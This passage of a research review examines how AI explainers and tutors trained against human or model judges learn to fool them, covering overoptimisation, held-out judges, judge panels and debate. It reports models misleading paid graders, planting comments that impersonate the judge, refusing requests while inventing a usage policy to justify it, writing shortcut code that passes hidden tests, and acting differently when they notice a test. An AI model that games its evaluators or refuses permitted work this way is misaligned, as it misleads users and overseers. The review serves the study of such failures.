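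In the main comparison, another judge model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, scored the lessons. Training raised the tutor's average from 69.1 to 84.2 out of 100. Its accuracy score rose by only 2.9 points, but its metacognition score rose from 37.0 to 82.6. In blind comparisons, teachers also preferred the trained tutor to other open tutoring systems. Gemini-3-Flash had the highest average, 90.4. It belongs to the same model family as the judge, which may have raised its score, but it may also simply be a very good tutor.

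The metacognition score more than doubled. This may be because students now reflect on their work, or because the tutor has learned to ask the kind of question that raises the score. A judge who reads the lesson may find it hard to tell these explanations apart, even if the judge is a teacher who had no influence on the training, but testing the students would distinguish them.

In *TACT*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had learners of English rate an AI tutor. To build it, they sorted what teachers did in 260 real online lessons into 13 strategies, such as hinting, flagging an error or correcting it directly. They then rewarded a small model for choosing a suitable strategy and level of support. The 50 learners rated it and several other tutors without knowing which was which, and it received the highest average, 5.54 out of 7.

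The learners were held-out judges, so the tutor could not have learned to please them in particular. The result suggests that a tutor can follow teachers' criteria and still be popular with learners. However, the researchers present its overall lead as descriptive, and a high rating for teaching behaviour is weak evidence of how much English anyone learned.

### Simulated students built from real records

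A simulated student is usually a language model instructed to act like a student, and it can be too easy to teach. Adak and colleagues report that teachers find simulated students unrealistically attentive, and that these students differ from real ones in the mistakes they make and how they learn. The model may also be able to give the right answer from the start, even while acting confused. A tutor trained on a student like this will get credit for explanations that would not help a person.

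One way to avoid the pretence is to leave language out of the student. Tio, Sinha and Varakantham (2026), in *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?*, use a formula. Each topic *v* has a hidden number *k*, drawn at random, for how much practice the student needs. After *n* exchanges on the topic, the probability that she answers well is

min(*n*/*k*, 1)

if she has mastered everything the topic builds on, and 0 otherwise. The tutor earns 10 points when she masters the final topic and loses 0.1 for each exchange before that. No words reach this student, so the tutor can't flatter or mislead her. For the same reason, training can teach it only which topic to choose next. A separate language model does the explaining, and this training has no effect on how well it explains.

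In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 60 simulated students meant to respond to words but behave like real people. They based each one on the records of a real person, using 30 chess players, 15 learners of English and 15 mathematics students. One person's records are too few to train a model, so they first trained a general student model on many people's records and then adapted a copy to each individual.

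They measured the simulators' *behavioural fidelity*, or how well they reproduce what the real person did, such as the move a player chose, and their *guidance responsiveness*, or how often they correct a wrong response after reading a tutor's advice. In chess, the simulators matched the player's actual move 51 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for GPT-5.4 simulating the same players. After advice, the simulators found the right move 91 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for GPT-5.4. In mathematics the difference in fidelity was much smaller, 64 per cent to 61.

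The responsiveness score is less realistic than the fidelity score. A simulator gets full marks by accepting every hint and arriving at the right answer. In chess and mathematics, a language model wrote the hints, and a chess engine or an answer key determined the answer they should lead to. The score therefore doesn't measure whether the simulator reacts as the real person would have, and that person might have misread or ignored the hint. A simulator that follows 91 per cent of hints may be another simulated student that is too easy to teach.

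Yang and colleagues then used the general chess student to train a tutor:

1. The tutor sees a position and the wrong move that a real player made in it.
2. It writes some advice.
3. The simulated student reads the advice and chooses a new move.
4. A chess engine rates how much better the new move is than the old one.
5. Two small classifiers scale this rating up or down. One checks whether the advice follows the intended teaching style, and the other penalises false statements about the board.

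This resembles an exam in which the chess engine supplies the correct answer. The exam alone would not detect a tutor that names the best move outright or gets the student to play it for a false reason, so the classifiers check for both.

Eight competitive players rated advice from three tutors without knowing which tutor had given it. They found no misleading error in 90.5 per cent of responses from the tutor trained with StudentSim, compared with 75.7 per cent for the same tutor before this training and 71.6 per cent for one trained with GPT-5.4 as the student. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the quality of the guidance 3.31 for the StudentSim tutor, 2.99 for the same tutor before this training and 3.08 for the GPT-5.4 one.

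Yang and colleagues attribute these gains to the more realistic student. But only the StudentSim tutor had the two classifiers in its reward, and one of them penalised false statements. The large difference in accuracy may come mostly from that penalty. The quality of guidance is a fairer comparison, and the difference there was small. The researchers argue that the classifiers belong to the method because they use the simulator's internal activity, which users can't access in GPT-5.4. Testing a version of StudentSim without the classifiers would have shown how much a realistic student contributes. As in the other studies, experts rated the advice, and no players tried to improve with it.

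### How often researchers have checked the judges against learning

Adak and colleagues examined 88 studies of tutors based on language models, published up to August 2026, and placed each on a five-step ladder by the strongest claim about learners that the study supports.

| Strongest evidence in the study | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Performance of a component or single response | 12 |
| Quality of the teaching | 49 |
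| What happened next in the task or conversation | 17 |
| Measured learning by people | 9 |
| Transfer to new material, or learning that lasted | 1 |

More than half of the studies stop at the second step, where a person or a model judges the teaching. Thirty-four report some later outcome for the learner or the task, but only ten of those measured human learning. According to the survey, the studies that did not measure it should not be treated as failures, since some were about simulated students or judge models and did not aim to show that anyone learned.

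The gap is widest for tutors that learn from a reward. Fifteen of the 88 studies trained a tutor, and only one of those measured human learning. In that five-month high school study, students whose practice problems adapted to them did better on an unassisted final exam than students given a fixed sequence. But that tutor was trained only to choose the next problem. The other 14 studies, including the one on the ETH tutor, did not measure whether people learned more.

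A trial of one tutor can show that it works, as the British trial did for supervised LearnLM, but it can't show whether a judge's scores predict learning. For that, researchers would need to compare the judge's scores for several tutors with test results from each tutor's students. The survey doesn't report any such correlation. It does note that judge models fail to reproduce human labels on some aspects of teaching, so a judge model could be imperfectly imitating teachers whose own opinions haven't been tested against student learning.

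The timing of the test matters too. The one study on the top step gave students a delayed mathematics test and found that immediate success and lasting learning do not always occur together. A reward measured at the end of the lesson, such as the ETH tutor's, could therefore favour the wrong tutor even with real students and honest judges.

In another trial, researchers followed schools for two years after giving students access to Khanmigo, the AI tutor from the online education provider Khan Academy. Access alone did not lead to much real tutoring. A judge of transcripts could not notice this, since a student who never starts a lesson, or gives up after two messages because the tutor keeps asking questions, leaves little or nothing to read.

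## Human graders and judge models misled in training, and the held-out judges that show it

Testing what listeners have learned is slow and expensive, and a second judge is a cheaper way to check the scores used as reward. A *held-out judge* is a person, model or program whose scores never affect what the explainer learns. Developers only compare these scores with those of the *training judge*, which supplies the reward. They don't use the held-out scores as reward, to filter training data or to decide which version of the model to keep.

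### What a second judge can reveal

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score for an answer as

score = true quality + bias + noise.

A judge's bias is whatever the judge consistently overrates, such as length or flattery. The training judge's average score can rise because the answers are better or because they appeal more to that bias, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which. A judge with different biases can help separate the two.

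Comparing a training judge's scores with a held-out judge's only measures bias that the two don't share. Suppose the mortgage adviser's average score for the assistant's explanations rises from 6 to 9 during training. One point is a real improvement, and the other two come from a reassuring tone that he likes too much. If the held-out judge is a colleague who doesn't care about tone, her average rises by only one point, and the two-point difference between their gains reveals his bias. If she likes the tone half as much as he does, her average rises by two points and the difference shrinks to one. If she likes it as much as he does, the difference disappears, even though two of the three points still come from tone.

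### A true score that rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quickly a judge's scores diverge from the true scores. They needed more ratings than they could afford to collect from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on its choices. They then optimised answers for the score of a smaller model, called the proxy, and used the gold model only to measure the results.

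One of their methods doesn't train the explainer at all. The explainer writes *n* answers to a question, and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. As *n* grows, the chosen answers become less typical of what the explainer usually writes. The researchers measure this distance as

*d* = √(log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*).

If the average gold score starts at 0, it follows the curve

gold score = *d*(α − β*d*),

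where α and β depend on the proxy. The slope of the curve is α − 2β*d*, so the gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the peak is a score of 1 at *d* = 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 147 answers.

| Answers to choose from | Distance *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
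| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The proxy's score rises all the way down this table, so a developer who saw only that score would not know when to stop. Researchers call the stretch after the peak *overoptimisation*. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the curve using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted what happened with up to 60,000.

Random noise can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. On average, the share of any gain in the proxy's score that is real is then

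variance of gold score / (variance of gold score + variance of noise).

If the two variances are equal, half of every gain in the proxy score is real. In that case, the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall they observed to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the proxy may keep rewarding extra length long after it stops helping.

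Larger proxies and proxies trained on more data did better. A penalty for moving too far from the original model only had the effect of stopping training earlier. For reinforcement learning, the curve was *d*(α − β log *d*), and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that it also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for how the curve depends on it.

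In this experiment, the held-out judge is right by definition, because "true quality" means the gold model's score. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out a second source of error, the difference between what people approve of and what they want.

### People who were paid to find the errors

Wen, Zhong and colleagues studied that second source in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They chose two tasks with known answers so they could compare people's approval with the truth.

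In the reading task, the model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments). It had to choose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and argue for its choice. In the programming task, it had to solve a difficult problem in Python, and a program counted as correct if it passed all the dataset's tests for that problem, 34 on average. The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters.

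Wen and colleagues trained two models for the reading task, each with a different reward model. One reward model was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two chatbots. For programming, there were too few human ratings to train a reward model. Graders in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the dataset.

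They then recruited 35 people for the reading task, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and ten students with coding experience for the programming task. The readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. The programmers had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. Everyone earned more for correct decisions, and no one knew whether an answer came from before or after training.

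| Training reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Graders' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed, so almost none of the rise in approval reflected real improvement. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the increase. In the first row, the graders were wrong more often than chance after training.

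The graders weren't careless. The readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71 to 90 per cent of graders, depending on the task and reward, so a few gullible people don't explain the result. The trained models' wrong arguments were more consistent and seemed to have better evidence. Their wrong programs were harder to read, yet often passed every test the grader wrote.

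These graders were held-out judges because their decisions were never used as reward. A developer relying on them would have concluded that training had worked. They failed because they shared weaknesses with the judges behind the reward, and only the known answers revealed this. In the programming task, the researchers had built those weaknesses in by basing the reward on graders' habits, so the reading results are better evidence of what ordinary human ratings can do.

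As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding them for matching the known answers. This removed most of the pressure to mislead. Accuracy improved, and the acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. But it didn't teach the reading model to explain its answers. Its explanations were generally unconvincing, and graders often said they were unsure.

The experiment doesn't show how experts with unlimited time would have done, but its time limits resemble the conditions in which people often rate chatbots. A mortgage adviser with a queue of explanations to score may have less than three minutes for each.

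### Which of a judge's weaknesses training finds

Training can also exploit weaknesses in judge models. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to solve arithmetic puzzles while a fixed copy of it judged the solutions. They tried four sets of instructions for the judge and used a program to check its verdicts. Early in training, the judge was good at rejecting wrong solutions under all four sets, but under three of them the solver later found ways to get wrong solutions accepted. Under the fourth and most explicit set, the judge remained good at rejecting wrong solutions, and training with it worked about as well as training on the program's verdicts.

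The tests at the start gave little warning because the solver wasn't yet producing the solutions that would later fool the judge. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, therefore measured the solver as well as the judge. For each known way of fooling a judge, they calculated its *exposure*,

exposure = *N* × *p* × *a*,

where *N* is the number of answers per training step, *p* is how often the model produces the pattern before training and *a* is how often the judge wrongly accepts it. The result is the number of times per step that training would reward the pattern.

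Suppose the assistant invents a clause in one explanation in 1,000, and the mortgage adviser accepts it 90 per cent of the time. The assistant words a penalty vaguely in one explanation in ten, and the adviser accepts that 30 per cent of the time. Over 1,000 explanations, training rewards an invented clause about once and vague wording 30 times. The assistant is therefore likely to learn vague wording first, even though an invented clause fools the adviser more reliably.

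Lyu and colleagues tested the idea by training a small model on mathematics problems against seven judge models. A separate program with the correct answers monitored the training but gave no reward. The model began exploiting the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 it started with the pattern that had the highest exposure. The pattern the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those runs, and the pattern the model produced most often came first in only two.

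Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The training method compares eight answers to the same problem, and if the judge accepts a share *q* of them, the push towards each accepted answer is

√(7(1 − *q*)/(8*q*)).

The judges accepted about 20 per cent of answers on hard problems, which gives a push of about 1.9, and about 64 per cent on easy ones, which gives a push of 0.7. A successful trick therefore gets a larger push when the model has few honest ways to earn the reward.

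Blocking a known trick didn't help for long. In two repeated runs, the researchers added a rule that rejected the previously successful pattern. Another pattern took its place, and exploitation began only 10 training steps later in one run and 20 in the other.

The experiment is better evidence of which weakness comes first than of how common exploitation is. The model produced these patterns on its own only 19 times in about 175,000 answers, so Lyu and colleagues first taught it to produce them. Without that teaching, no exploitation appeared within 300 training steps. The method also covers only known tricks. In some runs, a pattern with a higher acceptance rate later replaced the first one.

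### Larger judges

A larger judge isn't necessarily a safer one. Lyu and colleagues tested a judge with 35 billion parameters that almost never accepted 13 of the 14 patterns but accepted the remaining one on 85 per cent of problems. A specialised judge with half a billion parameters accepted each pattern on at most 0.4 per cent of problems. Accuracy on ordinary answers was also a poor guide to a judge's safety. Of two closely related judges, the more accurate one was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, and the other in only one.

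Simonds and colleagues had better results with a larger judge. GPT-4o was much less sensitive to its instructions than the small model and resisted attempts to fool it. With GPT-4o as the judge, a model that was better at calculus than GPT-4o improved from 50 to 67 per cent on problems from a university integration contest, where GPT-4o itself scored only 42 per cent. They leave open whether models will get better at exploiting judges faster than judges get better at noticing it.

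Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared judges of different sizes in a version of Gao's experiment. The gold judge, OpenAI's large open model gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 answers, and smaller judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters learned from its scores. Some of the smaller judges gave their scores immediately, and every model trained against one of these eventually got high scores from its own judge and falling scores from the gold judge. A larger judge mostly delayed the fall and raised the peak in the gold judge's scores, as in Gao's results.

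Other judges reasoned in writing before giving a score, which they had learned to do partly by imitating the gold judge's reasoning. The models trained against these judges also scored well with the gold judge, which would normally count as success. But the researchers read 100 answers from one of these models and found that it consistently deceived its judges instead of doing what users asked. The gold judge kept giving high scores even after the researchers added warnings about the deception to its instructions.

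The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. On the creative-writing section of a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 scored this small model at 89.6 per cent, higher than Gemini 2.5's 85.2. The deception worked less well on the benchmark's hard prompts, where the small model got only 39.1 per cent.

Liu and colleagues also trained reasoning judges on the gold judge's scores without having them imitate its reasoning. A 4-billion-parameter judge trained this way agreed with the gold judge almost as well as the earlier one (85.1 compared with 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement), but the models trained against these judges no longer fooled the gold judge. Imitating the gold judge's reasoning seems to have passed on weaknesses that didn't show up in the agreement score. This can't fully explain the gold judge's blind spot, since GPT-4.1 had no such connection to the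 training judge.

People noticed this deception as soon as they read the answers, whereas Wen's graders missed errors that a simple answer key revealed. In both cases, a source unlike the training judge exposed the problem.

### Panels of judges

A panel of models from different companies is one way to get varied judges. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as a held-out panel. They trained models to answer medical and scientific questions, while a separate judge model checked each answer against a list of criteria. One training judge was weak (GPT-4o-mini) and the other strong (gpt-oss-120b).

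Every 25 training steps, the researchers counted how often the whole panel rejected credit that an answer had newly earned for a criterion.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of training with the weak judge, the model was mostly learning to earn credit it didn't deserve. The true rates of undeserved credit may be higher than the table shows, because credit counted as undeserved only if every panel member rejected it. Results on a medical benchmark written by physicians support the panel's verdict. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge kept improving.

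The strong judge gave about a seventh as many undeserved credits as the weak one, but both made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. This makes it more plausible that the panel also shares some of these weaknesses, a possibility Mahmoud and colleagues do not rule out.

The panel's verdict also depended on whether the researchers gave it the list of criteria. With the list, it preferred the medical model trained with the strong judge to the untrained one on 85.8 per cent of questions, but when simply asked which answer was better, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent. Training had made the answers more complete, but also less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90 per cent of the weight in the criteria was for including something and less than 9 per cent was for avoiding something, so training mostly rewarded adding material.

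The weakness here was the criteria. The second mortgage adviser's independence doesn't help much if she uses the same checklist as the first and it omits false promises. Williams and Carroll's judge model likewise missed the harm in one chatbot's behaviour until they asked the judge about that behaviour directly.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no second judge. They show the model the criteria, have it write answers, and measure how likely it would be to write the same answers without seeing the criteria. This likelihood rises while the model is learning what the criteria require. In all four main runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, whereas the weak judge's scores were still rising at the end. The measure can show that useful learning has stopped, but it can't show whether the criteria were good.

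### Held-out tests with the same gaps

Programmers often use hidden tests for the same purpose as a held-out judge. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave coding agents hard problems and some of the tests for each, but withheld up to ten others. An agent that had only memorised the visible answers should fail the hidden tests.

On three of the 145 problems with clear specifications, one agent wrote a shortcut that didn't solve the problem in general but passed every test, visible and hidden. The hidden tests were a random sample from the same collection as the visible ones, so they had the same gaps. The hidden tests also wrongly flagged four honest attempts. Judge models that read the code did better, and two of them made no mistakes on these problems, although the experiment included only 12 confirmed cases of misbehaviour.

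These agents weren't being trained on the tests. If they were, the gaps would matter more, because shortcuts that pass would become more common. Separating the checks from the reward gives little protection if both come from the same source.

### How a judge stops being held out

A judge can lose its independence through use. Suppose developers train ten versions of the mortgage assistant and keep the one that the held-out adviser likes best. Her scores are never used as reward, but they now determine which version is kept. Gao's experiment with choosing the best of *n* answers shows that selection can favour a judge's mistakes even if nobody trains on the scores.

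Some of the damage comes from luck. If the ten versions are equally good and her average score for each contains normally distributed random error, the winner's score will be about 1.5 standard deviations too high. Having her score a fresh set of explanations would correct that, but if she prefers a reassuring tone, that bias will affect the new scores too.

A veto has a similar effect when developers can try again. Suppose she approves a bad version 10 per cent of the time, and the developers retrain and resubmit until she approves one. If her mistakes are independent, the chance that she approves at least one of ten bad versions is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. This is still much weaker pressure than training, which may involve many thousands of scores. So OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o episode to let test results block a launch is reasonable, but testers who have already rejected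 several versions are no longer an independent check on the next one. Developers could keep another judge for a single final comparison.

### Models that notice the test

Even a judge with no blind spots can score only the behaviour it sees, and a model may behave differently when it suspects a test. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic's models recognised a test and changed their behaviour in some scenarios, and that Anthropic thinks they may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports more generally, based on the institute's pre-release tests, that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

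A held-out judge can score a random selection of explanations that real buyers have already received, following Christiano's argument for random checks, so she doesn't need artificial tests. The assistant may still behave differently with real buyers if it can tell them from the simulated ones used in training.

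## Does the model learn to manipulate the judge instead? The cases compared

Using a separate judge usually removes the model's reward for manipulating the listener but creates one for manipulating the judge. The seven cases differ in how far a model can exploit this and in who is harmed when it does. Armstrong's two proposals have separate rows in the table.

| Case | Who judges | What the judge sees | Routes left open | What happened |
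|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with a filter | The user, with a judge model that can veto | The conversation | Listener, within the limits of the veto | The chatbot found ways of manipulating users that passed the veto |
| Armstrong's counterfactual oracle | An automated measurement | An answer nobody has read, and the outcome | Judge, if the answer can corrupt the measurement | A small network learned to predict accurately |
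| Armstrong's exam | An answer key | The listener's answer to a surprise question | Listener, through her answers | A proposal only, but an AI tutor rewarded by a simpler exam gave solutions away |
| Decoupled approval | A neural network that predicts future reward | An action drawn separately from the one carried out | Judge | Tampering fell to the level seen with secure rewards, in a task without persuasive text |
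| MONA | A judge model, in the language tasks | Each step, before its effects | Judge | Multi-step hacks stopped, but returned when a simulated outcome set the score |
| Prover-verifier games | A small model trained on known answers | The solution | Judge, limited by the known answers | Correct solutions became easier for people to check, and wrong ones may have become harder to catch |
| AI tutors | Teachers or judge models, sometimes with a test of the student | The lesson, including the student's replies | Judge and relay, plus listener if there is a test | Scores improved, but few studies measured what people learned |
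| Training judges checked by held-out judges | Reward models, judge models or simple tests | The answer | Judge | Models often learned to get wrong or useless answers accepted |

### Why the incentive moves to the judge

The argument that a model will learn to manipulate its judge has three premises: the reward is the judge's score, the judge makes mistakes that a text can exploit, and training strengthens whatever raises the score. If all three hold, training rewards exploiting the judge's mistakes. The argument applies equally to a listener who scores the explanation herself.

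The reward is not always the judge's score, however. In the counterfactual oracle, it comes from a measurement, and in Kirchner's game, known answers decide whether a convincing solution gains or loses. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, compared the two kinds of reward by training two small models on school arithmetic, using 12 pairings of model and judge. The judges accepted more answers as training went on, but average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than four percentage points. With two of the smallest judges, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 33 per cent to 9 per cent in one pairing and 2 per cent in the other.

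When Wang used the correct answers as the reward, the larger model gained 5.4 points. The smaller model didn't clearly improve even with this reward, so the judges don't fully explain its lack of progress. This reward can be used only for questions that have correct answers.

The judges' mistakes are easier to establish. In one of Wang's examples, a solution gets every step right except the last, where it adds 5, 8 and 28 and gets 31 instead of 41. A judge with 7 billion parameters accepted it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports cruder tricks by a Gemini model trained on competition-style mathematics with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or training on a judge model's scores.) The model learned to add comments impersonating the judge or another participant. By 30 per cent of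 the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained them. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

Better judges make fewer mistakes, but the model still learns to exploit the ones that remain. Wang trained the smaller model against three judges from one family, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Late in training, they accepted 99, 86 and 47 per cent of its wrong answers, respectively. Even the largest judge's rate had risen from 16 per cent before training.

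Researchers disagree about whether the judge's own ability or its lead over the model matters more. If the lead matters more, a judge that is safe today becomes less safe each time the model improves. Kenton and colleagues hold that the problem gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model. In one of Wang's comparisons, the judge with the larger lead was fooled 3.5 times sooner than a judge that was more capable in absolute terms, which counts against that view. But nearly all of Wang's judges were at least as large as the models they scored, and 12 pairings are too few to settle the question.

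The remaining premise, that training strengthens whatever raises the score, is true only of things the model already sometimes writes. Lyu and colleagues found that exploitation began only on hard problems, with tricks that were both common and often accepted. Stopping training early would also help, as in Gao's experiment, if developers could tell when the true scores had peaked.

Honest work can raise the score too. Kenton and colleagues instructed some models to give wrong answers, but training led the models back to solving the problems correctly, probably because this was the easier way to persuade the judge. Whether a model learns to manipulate its judge therefore depends on how effectively manipulation raises the score compared with honest work.

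### When the judge is harder to fool than the listener

Moving the incentive to the judge is an improvement if he is harder to manipulate than the listener, and he doesn't have to be infallible. Suppose a false explanation scores *H* when the judge believes it and *L* when he catches it, while an honest one scores *M*. If he believes a false explanation with probability *a*, its average score is *aH* + (1 − *a*)*L*. This beats the honest explanation only when

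*a* > (*M* − *L*)/(*H* − *L*).

Say the mortgage adviser gives 9 to a false promise he believes, 2 to one he catches and 8 to a careful explanation. The false promise then scores higher on average than the careful explanation only if he believes it more than 86 per cent of the time. If he finds caution tiresome and gives the careful explanation 6, the threshold drops to 57 per cent. If the assistant doesn't know the answer and he gives only 3 to an honest admission of that, a false answer scores higher on average if he believes it more than 14 per cent of the time.

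How a judge treats honest uncertainty can therefore matter as much as how many lies he catches. The relevant probability is that of the judge catching the particular trick being used, not his average over all false explanations.

Some evidence suggests that knowledge protects a judge. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that language models were equally persuasive for true and false claims when people were unsure of the answer. The models were less persuasive when they argued for a falsehood to someone already confident of the truth. An adviser who knows that the contract has a penalty should therefore resist the false promise better than a first-time buyer. But confidence alone is a poor qualification, because 45 per cent of the answers people gave with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong. A developer should choose judges by testing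 their accuracy, and keep testing them on what the explainer writes later in training.

Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) gives a formula for the variance of a panel's voting error. If *K* judges each err with probability ε and their errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is

ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (*K* − 1)ρ]/*K*.

Averaging three judges with uncorrelated errors reduces the variance to a third of a single judge's. If the correlation is 0.8, the variance is still 87 per cent of a single judge's. In the paper's test, the best of ten three-model panels judged 89.61 per cent of answers correctly, only slightly more than the best model alone at 89.55 per cent, because the top models shared most of their mistakes.

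### When fooling the judge harms the listener

A text that fools the judge may do the listener little harm. Liu and colleagues describe how their small model outscored much larger ones on a public benchmark. It refused the user's request, invented a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and declared its own refusal appropriate. The judge models scored these answers highly, but a user would see at once that she had received no help. If someone reads a few answers before release, the main loss is a wasted training run, as with the single bracket that satisfied a maths verifier.

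The outcome is worse when judge and listener share a weakness. Suppose the adviser believes 10 in 100 of the false explanations that the assistant writes before training, and the buyer would believe 60. If their mistakes are unrelated, six would fool both. Training against the adviser then replaces the false explanations he catches with ones he doesn't. Once nearly all of the remaining ones get past him, about 60 in 100 will fool the buyer if their mistakes are still unrelated, and nearly all will if everything that fools him also fools her. How well he protects her then depends on how often he rejects what she would believe after the assistant has adapted to him, much more than on his low error rate at the start.

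Some tricks harm people who never read the text. In the MONA loan task, the summaries passed on an applicant's nationality in a form the judge model missed, and this would have harmed the applicant.

So a fooled judge matters least when the listener can recognise the trick, is free to reject the explanation and is the only person affected. This favours a judge whose weaknesses differ from the listener's. Yet Kirchner's small verifier was useful because it resembled the human readers. A developer could use two judges, one similar to the listener to score clarity and one very different to check the facts. Rewarding the model according to the lower score would prevent a high score for clarity from making up for a low score for accuracy.

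### Putting an opponent before the judge

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to make the judge's mistakes harder to exploit. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, a judge picks the winner, and each system has a reason to expose the other's errors. The proposal relies on the truth being easier to defend than a lie.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Each question had two possible answers, and each debater argued for one of them over three rounds. They could quote from the story, and a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly. The paper compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer that is wrong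 half of the time, and the judge can question the model.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

In earlier research, people who could read the stories answered 89 per cent of such questions correctly, so debate brought the human judges close to that level.

Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive, mainly by having them write several arguments and using the one that another model rated most convincing. This made the model judges more accurate in debate, where an opponent argued the other side, but less accurate in consultancy, where one model argued alone. An adviser who reads a single explanation and scores it is in the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

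The verified quotations probably explain much of the result. Khan and colleagues accept that without them, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story. In a debate over the mortgage, the invented refinancing clause would lack the verification mark, and the opponent could quote the real penalty. The debaters' only advantage over the judge was access to the text, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when they also reason better. Consultancy may also be too easy to beat. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, object that it is artificially weak when the consultant has to defend an answer it would not have chosen.

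Later experiments trained the debaters, as proposed in 2018. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points after training, with no such gain for consultants. Kenton and colleagues then tested whether debate keeps an explainer honest under heavy training. They gave their mathematics model a second role as a critic that argues against the solution. The judge votes eight times. The explainer's reward is the share of votes that support the solution, *r*, and the critic's reward is 1 − *r*.

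With debate, the model's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent for training on the judge's score alone and 77.3 per cent for training on the correct answers, so debate closed 45 per cent of the gap. More importantly, accuracy then stayed near its peak, while without a critic it fell. A developer who can't tell when accuracy has peaked may train past that point, but would lose little accuracy with debate.

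The critic had its own incentive to manipulate the judge. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing at length, so the researchers capped critiques at 150 words. They think that models trained by debate will hack the judge unless something restrains them. When they weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations, and the explainer answered in capital letters. Even so, letting the explainer reply improved its accuracy. In a similar experiment that Kenton and colleagues cite, accuracy also rose while the critic was fooling the judge with spurious objections.

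This may be acceptable for the listener. She reads the explanation but not the critic's arguments, so the critic's manipulation can affect her only by changing what the explainer learns. A critic that persuades the judge that good warnings are flaws would still do damage.

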